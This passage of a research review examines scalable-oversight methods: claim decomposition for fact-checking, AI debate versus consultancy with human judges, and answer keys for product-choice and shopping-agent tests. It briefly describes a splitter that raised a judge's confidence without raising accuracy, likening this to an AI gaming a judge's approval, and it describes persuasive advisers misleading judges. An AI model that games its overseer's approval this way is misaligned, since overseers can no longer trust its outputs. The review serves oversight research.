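The study's main positive result is the third row's gain of 0.0625 over the undivided claim. Its main negative result is on MMM-Fact, where giving the model the claim's parts followed by repeated evidence lowered macro-F1 by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688. The same treatment made no significant difference on COVID-Fact.

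Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches the parts. But the conditions behind the gain and the loss also differ in whether the model received the correct verdict on every part. It did on PHEMEPlus, whereas MMM-Fact has no such verdicts. In a fairer comparison, within the table, matching evidence raised the score by 0.040 when the model had the correct verdicts and lowered it by 0.032 when it did not. Without verdicts, even whether splitting beats leaving the claim whole depends on the measure, because the last row has slightly higher balanced accuracy than the first (0.622 against 0.607).

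Matching evidence alone didn't help, possibly because selecting sentences removes context. A sentence saying that burglaries in Eastbrook doubled would match part C, but the next sentence might explain that the police had changed how they count burglaries.

Balanced accuracy in the third row is also surprisingly low, at 0.656, even though the model was given the right evidence and the right verdict on every part. The model may be bad at combining verdicts. The labels may also conflict, because the verdicts on whole claims came from PHEME and those on the parts came from the three doctoral students.

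In a more realistic test, models predicted the verdicts on the parts. With Qwen's own predictions, macro-F1 was 0.596 when the evidence matched and 0.434 when it was repeated. Akhter and colleagues argue that a predictor that often answers "unverified" does less damage than one that gives definite but wrong verdicts. Their support for this is weak, because their cautious predictor led to scores of 0.584 and 0.442, very close to Qwen's, and the scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.12.

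For an oversight experiment, the useful comparison would give nobody the correct verdicts and change only the evidence that each judge sees.

### Weaker and stronger judges

Splitting a claim tends to help judges that do poorly on the whole claim. Hu and colleagues compared two models on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. With the finest split, balanced accuracy rose from 55% to 57% for the weaker model, AlignScore, but fell from 80% to 71% for the stronger one, MiniCheck.

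They explain the pattern as a trade between easier questions and added noise. If $A_{\text{whole}}$ and $A_{\text{parts}}$ are the judge's accuracies on whole claims and on parts, $r$ is the chance that the search for evidence on the whole claim goes wrong, and $E$ is the combined noise from splitting and from searching many times, the change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{parts}}(1-E) - A_{\text{whole}}(1-r)$$

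Suppose $E$ is 15% and $r$ is 5%. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole claims to 75% on parts gains about seven points, while a strong judge whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% loses about four. Hu and colleagues did not measure the noise terms, so the formula describes the pattern but does not predict whether splitting helps or hurts a given judge.

One experiment tested how the length of a text changes the effect of splitting it. It combined labelled sentences from Bing Chat's answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and used GPT-4o to split each into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it was 0.62 without splitting, peaked at 0.73 with six parts and fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of parts was no greater than the number of sentences.

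A companion test is less convincing. Hu and colleagues lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that come before them on Wikipedia, but kept the original labels. Any added sentence could be unsupported, so some of those labels are probably wrong for the longer claims.

### Training a model to split

If the best part size depends on the judge, a splitter could learn that size from the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to decide, part by part, whether to split again. It found that one judge was most confident about single facts and another about chunks of four facts.

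Lu and colleagues rewarded their splitter for raising the judge's confidence, measured as the difference between the probabilities the judge gives to "true" and "false". They could not reward it for the judge's accuracy, because the new parts it created had no labels. Across their tests, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

For claims of two or four facts written by PerplexityAI, the trained splitter raised the judge's accuracy by 0.12 on average. On ChatGPT's claims, the judge's confidence rose without any such gain in accuracy. On four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, the judge's accuracy was 0.652 with the trained splitter and 0.844 with an existing prompt, yet the judge was slightly more confident with the trained splitter. An AI system trained on a judge's approval can likewise learn to raise the judge's confidence without improving its accuracy.

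In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a splitter on sentences with known labels, rewarding it for verdicts that matched the labels and for parts that met a quality checklist. With this splitter, macro-F1 averaged 71.8% over six tests, compared with 69.8% for the best existing prompt and 65.9% for the method of Lu and colleagues. However, another method or a larger model had a higher macro-F1 on four of the six tests. When the splitter was trained only on the judge's verdicts, it produced fewer parts and did worse on FELM than with no training.

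In the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, both splitters did poorly on Bing Chat's long answers. The older one made fewer than two parts per answer and caught only 8% of the unsupported answers. The new one made about 31 parts per answer and caught 50%, but accepted only 61% of the supported answers. With a different, stricter judge, its macro-F1 on these answers was just 19%. When answers have so many parts, even a slight tendency to reject parts can lead a judge to reject almost every answer.

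### Judging the parts in the light of the whole

Splitting can also force a claim into the wrong pieces, such as "in 2019", which means little without the rest of the sentence. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had models break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each. On FEVER's short claims, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%.

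Their fix still splits the claim and collects quotations for each piece, but the model then checks whether the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim and revises its verdict accordingly. With this added step, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER recovered to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the rigid split had lowered accuracy, the step recovered about 53% of the loss.

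Most of the harm came from the fixed list of questions. When Dey and Collomosse had Gemma2-9B split claims into single facts, it scored 93.3% on FEVER, higher than without splitting. On three other datasets, splitting claims this way sometimes helped and sometimes hurt by a few points.

Checking the full claim in this way does not reliably catch what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork, where each piece has support but the sources describe different events. For the Eastbrook claim, one article might report a 10% budget cut, and another might report that burglaries doubled in a different city of the same name. Judges who each see only one part cannot notice this. Dey and Collomosse therefore add a final check, which compares short passages of the evidence with the full claim and can overturn the verdict. But a judge who sees the full claim and all the evidence no longer has limited context,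 so a decomposition experiment that adds such a judge should also report the results without one.

### True parts, misleading claim

Suppose the records confirm parts A to D. The Eastbrook claim can still mislead in several ways.

**Causal wording.** If the splitter drops part E, nobody checks whether the cut caused the rise. Hu and colleagues give a real example, a claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The split kept the cancellations and the deportations but lost the reason. Their corrected version repeats the reason in both parts. Magomere and colleagues' splitter lists causes, comparisons and negations before it writes the parts. The link can still be hard to check when the split keeps it, because council records and police statistics can show that the cut came before the rise but not that it caused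 the rise.

Part D may be true only because Eastbrook is the largest city in the region. Its residents could still be less likely to suffer a burglary than people in the other cities. Splitting a claim can also remove a comparison. If the claim is that burglaries rose faster than robberies, the parts "burglaries rose" and "robberies rose" can both be true even when the claim is false.

Splitting a claim more finely cannot reveal a fact that the claim omits. For example, Eastbrook might have absorbed several suburbs in 2021, so that the later statistics cover twice as many homes. Part C would then be true as worded but misleading. Dey and Collomosse class omission as a separate kind of failure that their method does not solve.

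Someone has to add the missing question. ClaimDecomp's annotators wrote questions that a claim only implies as well as those it states, but Akhter and colleagues point out that the annotators could see the journalist's justification as they wrote. Giving workers these questions would therefore reveal much of the fact-checker's reasoning. In an oversight experiment, the opposing expert could raise the boundary change instead, if the rules allow more than quotes, which those of Ought's film-review experiment did not.

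### Right verdicts from wrong steps

Most fact-checking datasets label only the whole claim, so they can't be used to check whether a correct verdict came from correct verdicts on the parts. In the five-part example, the rule rejects 93% of claims with one false part, but the judge gets all five parts right only 59% of the time. More than a third of these correct rejections therefore include a wrong verdict on at least one part.

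The problem is worse when judges are bad at spotting false parts. In the study by Akhter and colleagues, Qwen caught only 31% of them. A judge that catches 31% of false parts and passes 90% of true ones would still reject 55% of five-part claims with one false part. In over two fifths of those rejections, the judge would have missed the false part and rejected the claim because it wrongly marked a true part as false.

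A model can also accept a claim and cite evidence that doesn't support it. Dey and Collomosse used a separate language model to test whether the evidence cited for each accepted claim implied it. On one set of claims, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right 67% of the time when it judged claims whole, but its evidence passed this test for only 30% of the claims it accepted. Some of these failures are false alarms, because the test is strict. On data with human-selected evidence, only 79% of the accepted claims that were true passed it.

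Several datasets have annotations below the level of the whole text:

| Dataset | Texts | Annotation of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Akhter and colleagues | 399 rumours from Twitter | 1,169 subclaims labelled true, false or unverified, with the sentences that justify each label |
| WiCE | Claims from Wikipedia | Subclaims written by a language model, with evidence selected by people |
| ClaimDecomp | PolitiFact claims | Questions that the claim states or implies |
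| FELM | ChatGPT's answers | A label for each segment, with comments and links |
| BingChat | Bing Chat's answers | A label for each single-sentence claim |

Only about 8% of the subclaims in the set by Akhter and colleagues are false, roughly 97 in total, which is few for measuring how often a scheme catches a false part. For BingChat, Hu and colleagues called an answer unsupported if any sentence in it was refuted. The label for the whole answer therefore follows the all-parts-must-pass rule by construction, and a test that uses this label can't detect an answer that misleads with true sentences.

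Labels for the parts of a claim are useful only if the decomposition method being tested uses the same parts. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), which has labels for single facts, compared how people and ChatGPT split 277 sentences into claims. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. An experimenter who wants to score the individual steps should therefore fix the split in advance and give every group of judges the same parts. Testing how well a method splits claims is a separate experiment, which needs people to label any new parts.

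## Debate experiments with human judges on disputed claims

Most decomposition experiments have used language models as judges, but several debate experiments have used humans, who often have an opinion about a claim before the debate starts. Two of these experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on recent science and technology, recorded the judges' opinions first and then measured how debate changed them.

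### Consultancy as the comparison

Both studies compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for an assigned side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. Its judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The consultant had read the story and argued for the correct answer half the time. To keep the amount of argument equal, the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater.

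Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people find convincing. Because the adviser is right half the time, always believing the adviser scores 50%, the same as guessing. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. With GPT-4 in the expert's role, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two.

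The even split also makes consultancy easier to beat. Elasky and colleagues point out that a consultant that has to defend an answer it would not endorse may be an artificially weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that AI judges did slightly better with an open consultant than with a debate when the consultant chose correctly, and much worse when it chose wrongly.

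Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Confirmation bias*, in which 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model they knew was right most of the time. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made no significant difference overall, although it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. Participants were right 71% of the time, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

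### COVID-19 claims and judges with strong views

Rahman and colleagues selected 121 claims from CheckCOVID and used that dataset's expert labels as the correct answers. They favoured claims on which people's existing beliefs might affect their answers, and excluded claims whose truth depends on the date. One claim is "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness."

To find judges with clear views, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of the virus, vaccines and masks. They selected 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge received claims related to the survey questions. Before and after each session, the judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

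In the debate arm, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy arm, a single copy argued for its assigned side, also for three rounds. The AI advisers could cite web sources, but the judges could rely only on the advisers' arguments. Each arm had 448 usable sessions, averaging about 11 minutes. Rahman and colleagues balanced true and false claims across participants, so always answering "true" would have scored about 50%.

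| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was about 15 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the gap for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The paper says that debate helps mainstream judges most, but its test of whether the advantage differs between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13).

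The ten-point gap is harder to interpret because the study didn't assign judges to the two arms at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice, and were chosen for qualities that probably help in weighing arguments. Accuracy before the sessions was similar in both arms, so the debate judges probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at judging.

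The result also depends on how often the consultant was right. The paper reports that judges reached the right answer in 84% of the 218 sessions where the consultant argued for the correct side, and in 37% of the other 230. If an adviser that chose its own side were right 70% of the time, and judges responded to it the same way, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% = 70%, the same as with debate. With a more reliable adviser, judges would be more accurate on average than with debate, but they would still accept many of the adviser's mistakes.

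Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Treated as probabilities, the ratings had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

Only language models judged the second set of claims, on climate change, so it provides no evidence about human judges. Rahman and colleagues took these claims from Climate-FEVER and report 146 true and 37 false ones, which add up to 183, although they give the total as 184. Always answering "true" would be 79.8% accurate (146/183), so macro-F1 would be a better measure than accuracy.

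### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten topics on which most people have only weak opinions, including supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and 3D-printed organs. They prepared ten pairs of statements on each topic, 100 in all. One statement in each pair is true and comes from a reliable source, such as NASA. The other is false, and the researchers wrote it to sound about as plausible. The judge has to pick the true one.

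These are factual questions, but few people argue about them. No specialist checked the statements, and at least one item is doubtful. The statement labeled true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the one labeled false is that the government paid for research into such flights and later decided they were not viable. The government paid to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a judge could reasonably pick the statement labeled false.

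Carro and colleagues first asked each participant a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and grouped participants by whether their general belief was correct. Where one group was much larger, the researchers removed some of its responses at random. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and either read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. Each person judged only one item, so nobody could improve with practice as in the COVID-19 study.

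Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

### Why a start below 50% matters

A person who guesses between two statements is right half the time. The debate group started nearly nine points below that, so more than half of its 16-point gain only brought it up to the level of guessing. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, with a 95% interval for their accuracy of 47% to 67%. Because the interval includes 50%, this group's results alone don't show that people judge such statements better than chance after a debate.

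Low initial accuracy also leaves more mistakes to correct. In this group, 54 people were wrong at first and 38 were right, and 23 changed their answers. If those 23 had changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth, about 13.5 of them would have moved from wrong to right and 9.5 from right to wrong, raising accuracy by about four percentage points. In fact, 19 moved to the right answer and four to the wrong one, so most of the gain needs another explanation.

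The main group started low partly because people with a mistaken general belief usually chose the false statement that went with it, and only 20% of them were right before the debate. But the other groups in the study also contained many such people and started between 50% and 52%, so chance probably lowered the main group's starting accuracy as well.

Two of those other groups provide a better estimate. Their members read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Neither rise was significant after correction. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is therefore closer to ten points than to 16, but the final accuracy is clearly above guessing (interval 53% to 64%).

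The discussions themselves did not improve accuracy. In the group of 127, it went from 63.0% to 62.2% after judges talked to each other, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. A further 89 people answered one question before the debate and a different one on the same general topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second. The reported p-value of 1.0 comes from comparing 58.43% with guessing, not with 50.56%, because the two questions might not be equally hard.

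The paper suggests that the benefit carries over, because this group's final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. A true difference of that size could eliminate the whole benefit, so whether it carries over remains uncertain.

### Who changed their minds

The share of initially right judges who end up wrong and the share of initially wrong judges who end up right depend much less on a group's initial accuracy. Both studies publish enough figures to calculate these shares. The calculation covers the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study and all three debate groups in the other study.

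| Study | Format | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 16% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both studies, debate did better than consultancy because far fewer judges gave up a correct answer. A consultant who is wrong half the time persuades many judges of something false, and an opponent seems to prevent most of that. Debate corrected no more of the mistaken judges than consultancy did, apart from differences small enough to be chance.

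The pattern did not appear among the sceptics in the COVID-19 study, whose changes of mind did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.39). The selection of the debate judges may also have affected the results in the first two rows. But the second study found the same pattern even though it assigned a new person to each session, which makes the pattern more credible.

### Agreement with experts as a measure of accuracy

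The COVID-19 study scored judges against CheckCOVID's expert labels, so a judge who rejected a label counted as wrong, however good their reasons. The 70.1% accuracy after debate is the share of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with those labels. Some people will not accept that as a measure of accuracy on a disputed topic.

There is still a good case for using the key. Oversight schemes are supposed to help people without expertise reach the conclusions they would reach with it, and expert verdicts are the best available guide to those conclusions. The claims are also much narrower than the general disputes about vaccines and masks. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics agreed with the key in 59% to 62% of sessions, and mainstream judges in 63% to 64%. The two groups should have been much further apart if the key only reflected one camp's opinions.

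Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because many of them have no objective answer. Without one, an experimenter could measure whether a debate changed people's opinions, but not whether their judgment had improved.

The main argument against the measure is that debate may lead people towards the expert view whether or not it is correct. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI advisers reliable web sources for the side marked correct in the answer key and misinformation sources for the other side. Reliable sources were plentiful, but the misinformation often had to be found through targeted searches of unreliable websites. A judge could therefore do well by noticing which side cited more respectable sources, without following the argument. This is a sensible habit, and real disputes often have a similar imbalance of sources. But when the experts are wrong, a judge with this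 habit would adopt their mistake and be scored as correct.

Some labels also depend on how a judge reads the wording. One claim is "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19." A judge who thinks "often" requires more than a few studies might reasonably reject it even after reading the same articles as the experts. Judges who are wary of official statements may reject such claims more often, in which case a comparison between belief groups partly measures how much evidence each group demands.

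Expert agreement is a reasonable measure for comparing two schemes on narrow claims like these, as long as the report describes the score as agreement with the experts. It can't show whether debate would help people notice an expert mistake. Testing that would require claims on which the experts later changed their verdict and debaters who have only the earlier evidence. The debaters may need to be human, since a language model's training data may include the later verdict.

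## Product and purchase choices

The question "Which laptop should I buy?" has no answer until someone specifies what the buyer wants, whereas a claim about COVID-19 is true or false no matter who asks.

### The answer depends on the weights

Suppose an expert scores two laptops from 0 to 10. Laptop A gets 9 for battery life and 5 for speed, and laptop B gets 6 and 8. If a buyer puts a weight of $w$ on battery life and $1-w$ on speed, the totals are:

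$$V_A = 9w + 5(1-w) = 5 + 4w \qquad\qquad V_B = 6w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 2w$$

Both laptops score 7 when $w = 0.5$. A student who works in libraries all day might set $w = 0.7$, so A wins by 7.8 to 6.6. For a video editor with $w = 0.3$, B wins by 7.4 to 6.2. Two experts could honestly recommend different laptops, and an experimenter who hasn't fixed $w$ can't mark either of them wrong.

Even with a stated weight, a small change in a score can reverse the answer when the weight is near 0.5. At $w = 0.55$, A leads by 7.2 to 6.9, but if B's speed really deserved a 9, B would win by 7.35 to 7.2. The weight itself may also be unclear, since a buyer who says that battery life matters "a bit more" could mean 0.52 or 0.65. The safest pairs are those in which the same laptop wins for every weight the buyer could plausibly have meant. But such pairs can be too easy. A third laptop with 5 for battery life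 and 4 for speed loses to both others at any weight, and hardly any judge would need help to reject it.

### Facts about the buyer

A single fact about the buyer can also settle a choice. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell imagine a debate about whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, and the debater for Bali replies that this person prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the Bali debater wins by answering that it is January. In another version, the Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

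Research on Bali cannot reveal that this traveller likes heat or lacks a passport. If the traveller is the judge, they can confirm both immediately, so the judge knows more than the experts on these points. A hired judge has to rely on a written profile, which must cover whatever the experts might bring up.

In a decomposition experiment, the facts also have to reach the right worker. The worker who compares the two climates needs to know the month. In Irving and Askell's example, the traveller also hates jet lag and medication hasn't helped, which the worker who compares the flights needs to know. Workers who all read a long profile no longer have limited context, but if each reads only part of it, someone has to guess in advance which facts matter for which subtask.

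### Five possible answer keys

| Answer key | What a correct answer shows | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile with stated weights | The scheme applied the given preferences | The profile may not describe any real buyer |
| Payoffs set by the experimenter | The judge found the choice that pays most | The task can turn into arithmetic |
| Laboratory tests by a consumer organisation | The product does better on what the laboratory measures | The tests ignore the buyer's circumstances |
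| The buyer's own choice after long research | The scheme predicted what an informed buyer picks | The buyer may choose badly |
| Satisfaction or returns months later | The purchase turned out well | Nobody learns how the rejected product would have done |

Economists call the second key "induced values". The experimenter might pay a participant £1 for each point their chosen laptop scores, with battery life given a weight of 0.7. Laptop A is then worth £7.80 and laptop B £6.60, regardless of the participant's own taste in laptops.

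When the right answer is known, the experimenter can also see how well people choose. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 31 experiments with 8,200 participants on decisions such as how much to save or how hard to work for a given wage. In the eight experiments where the researchers knew the best decision, participants responded too weakly to changes in conditions. A participant whose payment depends mostly on a product's battery life may likewise give battery life too little weight and the other criterion too much.

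In most of the other experiments, the best decision depended on the participants' own preferences. Even so, in all 31, most participants thought their decision might not be the best one for them. Raising the payments tenfold did not meaningfully change this uncertainty. These were short decisions with one changing quantity, so someone who has spent weeks comparing laptops may be more certain. But the results give reason to doubt that buyers always choose what is right for them. Irving and Askell suggest that people may answer more accurately if asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument.

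Choosing a product also changes what people think of the alternatives. Hajdu and Krusper (2024), in *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?*, showed participants pairs of invented investment portfolios and asked them to estimate how likely each was to pay out. Some participants chose one portfolio from each pair and others received one at random. Choosing widened the gap between the estimates for the owned portfolio and the other one by 5.1 percentage points, almost entirely because people gave lower estimates for the portfolio they had rejected.

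A buyer who says months later that laptop A was clearly better may think so because they bought it. When Hajdu and Krusper had participants record their estimates before choosing, this effect disappeared. An experimenter who uses the buyer's choice as the answer key should ask for ratings of both products before the choice. This doesn't help with satisfaction scores, which come after the purchase and often take as long to arrive as the outcome of a forecast.

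### How well user ratings match laboratory tests

Online ratings are a tempting substitute for all these keys because they are free and cover nearly every product. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. It covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as car seats and smoke alarms, where buyers largely agree on what counts as better.

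A product with a higher average rating than another had only a 57% chance of also performing better in the tests, compared with 50% for guessing, according to an announcement by CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university. The ratings often rested on too few reviews, and they didn't predict resale prices. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher) later replicated the weak link between ratings and test scores.

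Suppose an experimenter asks which of two products performs better and uses the ratings as the answer key. If the tests are right, the key is wrong 43% of the time. Under the earlier formula for a faulty key, every measured difference between schemes is then the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.14, so a real gap of 20 percentage points would appear as less than three.

Other marketing researchers disputed what the mismatch means. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, partly for statistical reasons. Another commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, argued that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality. It added that people combine reviews with other sources and that only a small minority use Consumer Reports.

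The average review rating isn't a good answer key, because it mixes the tastes of many people, all of whom had already decided to buy the product. Laboratory scores contain errors too, as any expert panel's verdicts do, but they are at least evidence on a definite question, such as which of two air filters removes more dust. Reviews are still useful for the experts to quote, since they can cover things a laboratory doesn't measure, such as whether a keyboard is pleasant to type on.

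### Scoring products one criterion at a time

The natural way to split a product choice is to list the criteria, give each a weight, score every product on every criterion and add up the results. One worker might see only the battery test of laptop A, and another only the speed test of laptop B. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is the product's score on it, the total is:

$$V = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

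Random mistakes partly cancel in this sum. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the weights are exact, the error of the total is:

$$\sigma_V = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When four criteria are weighted equally and each score is typically off by one point, the average is typically off by half a point. A few bad workers can therefore do less damage to a product choice than to the verdict on a claim whose parts must all pass, unless the workers all make the same mistake.

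Adding up scores is wrong when a product has to meet a minimum. If a laptop can't run the buyer's software, longer battery life won't make up for it. The experimenter then needs a first step that removes unsuitable products.

Experiments on this kind of splitting go back decades. *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* asked two groups to evaluate options twice, each time both as a whole and criterion by criterion. One group saw three criteria per option and the other saw five. In both groups, the criterion-by-criterion totals contained significantly less random error than the overall evaluations. The formula predicts that going from three equally weighted criteria to five cuts the error by another 23%, but the number of criteria made no significant difference. The formula doesn't account for the mistakes people also make when setting the weights.

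In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people evaluated colleges in two studies and job applicants in a third. Participants rated the options overall and criterion by criterion, and also compared them in pairs. With 10 options, the criterion-by-criterion ratings matched the paired comparisons more closely than the overall ratings did. With 60 options, this advantage disappeared, which matters for choosing among the many products in a large shop.

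Participants in all three studies still preferred to give overall ratings. One possible reason, which Arkes and colleagues tested, is that an overall rating makes it easier to include an appealing criterion that shouldn't count, such as an applicant's charm. In the third study, splitting the rating generally produced a sharper distinction between the most and least relevant criteria.

These results show that people are more consistent when they split a choice, but not that they choose better, because the paired comparisons came from the same participants and could contain the same mistakes. A doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), tested two standard weighting methods for agreement with overall judgments, stability over time and agreement with an objective criterion. It found that the benefit of dividing the problem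 depended on which of these three measures the researcher used.

### Splitting a criterion changes its weight

People tend to give a criterion more weight when it is split into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave participants three objectives and described some in more detail than others, using three to six criteria in total. Participants put significantly more weight on the more detailed objectives. The effect appeared with several methods of collecting weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the weights were derived from overall judgments.

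One explanation is that people start by giving every listed criterion the same weight and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* found support for this among employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the electricity system.

In the laptop example, suppose the buyer's true weight on battery life is 0.6, so that A should win, but the buyer adjusts only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With two criteria, the weight on battery life starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.55, and A still wins by 7.2 to 6.9. Now suppose someone splits speed into processor speed and start-up time, and each laptop scores the same on both as it did on speed. The weight on battery life then starts at one third and ends at about 0.47, and B wins by 7.07 to 6.87, although neither the laptops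 nor the buyer's tastes have changed.

The size of the effect for any one buyer is uncertain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over a large group tend towards even weights and don't describe what individuals do. In the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it. The paper suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the criteria, and only partly how much more they care about one than another.

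A similar effect exists when money is at stake. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) had people choose between gambles whose payoffs depended on which of several events occurred. When the display listed one event as two, the share of people choosing the gamble that paid more in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Each further split raised the share by a smaller amount.

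An expert who wants laptop B to win can cheat an oversight scheme without lying, by proposing processor speed, start-up time and graphics as separate criteria while leaving battery life whole. The wrong laptop could then win even if every worker further down scored honestly. The experimenter can prevent this by asking the buyer to weight the broad criteria before anyone splits them, and then dividing each weight among the parts.

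### How shopping-agent tests define a correct purchase

Tests of AI shopping agents also have no ready-made answer key, and most create one by turning preferences into requirements. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts with a real Amazon product and uses a program to set about ten requirements that the product meets. A language model then writes the shopper's request. Some requirements appear in the request, some are in a profile that the agent has to look up, and the agent can learn the rest only by asking a suitable question. A purchase is correct if it is the original product or another one that meets every requirement.

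The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, made a correct purchase in 57.1% of the 662 tasks. GPT-5.4 met 81.0% of the requirements, but only 47.0% of its purchases were correct. It met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the request and about 70% of those that were in the profile or that it had to ask about. Nearly all the models read the profile, so most of the difficulty was in using what they read. If decomposition helps here, it may be because a worker who checks only one requirement can't overlook it.

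*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used people to build its answer key. Experts wrote or checked requirements for open-ended requests, for example turning "a rice cooker suitable for a family of three to four" into a capacity of around three litres. Annotators then looked for products that met every requirement. For a request about a gaming mouse, only 3 of 34 candidates met them all. The experts and annotators spent more than 4,000 hours on the project, or over 27 hours for each of the 145 questions that were kept.

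GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% on this test and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.82%. Tou and colleagues had removed questions that most of the tested agents could answer, so the scores understate how well the models handle ordinary shopping. An AI model did some of the marking and agreed with people on 81% of its decisions about whether a product met a requirement. If the people were always right and the model's errors went equally in both directions, its errors would shrink measured differences between agents by more than a third.

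*ShopSimulator* (2026) gives partial credit. Its score depends on whether the product is in the right category and within the price limit, and on what share of the requested attributes and options it has. The score weights these attributes and options equally instead of using weights chosen by the buyer, so an agent that gets the colour wrong loses as much as one that gets the size wrong, even if the buyer would accept the wrong colour.

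Strict requirements avoid this problem, but they remove the hardest part of shopping, which is weighing trade-offs. If the requirement is ten hours of battery life, a laptop either meets it or doesn't, and the buyer never has to decide how much speed to give up for an eleventh hour. A test made only of such requirements can't show whether a scheme handles trade-offs well.

### What sways an AI shopper

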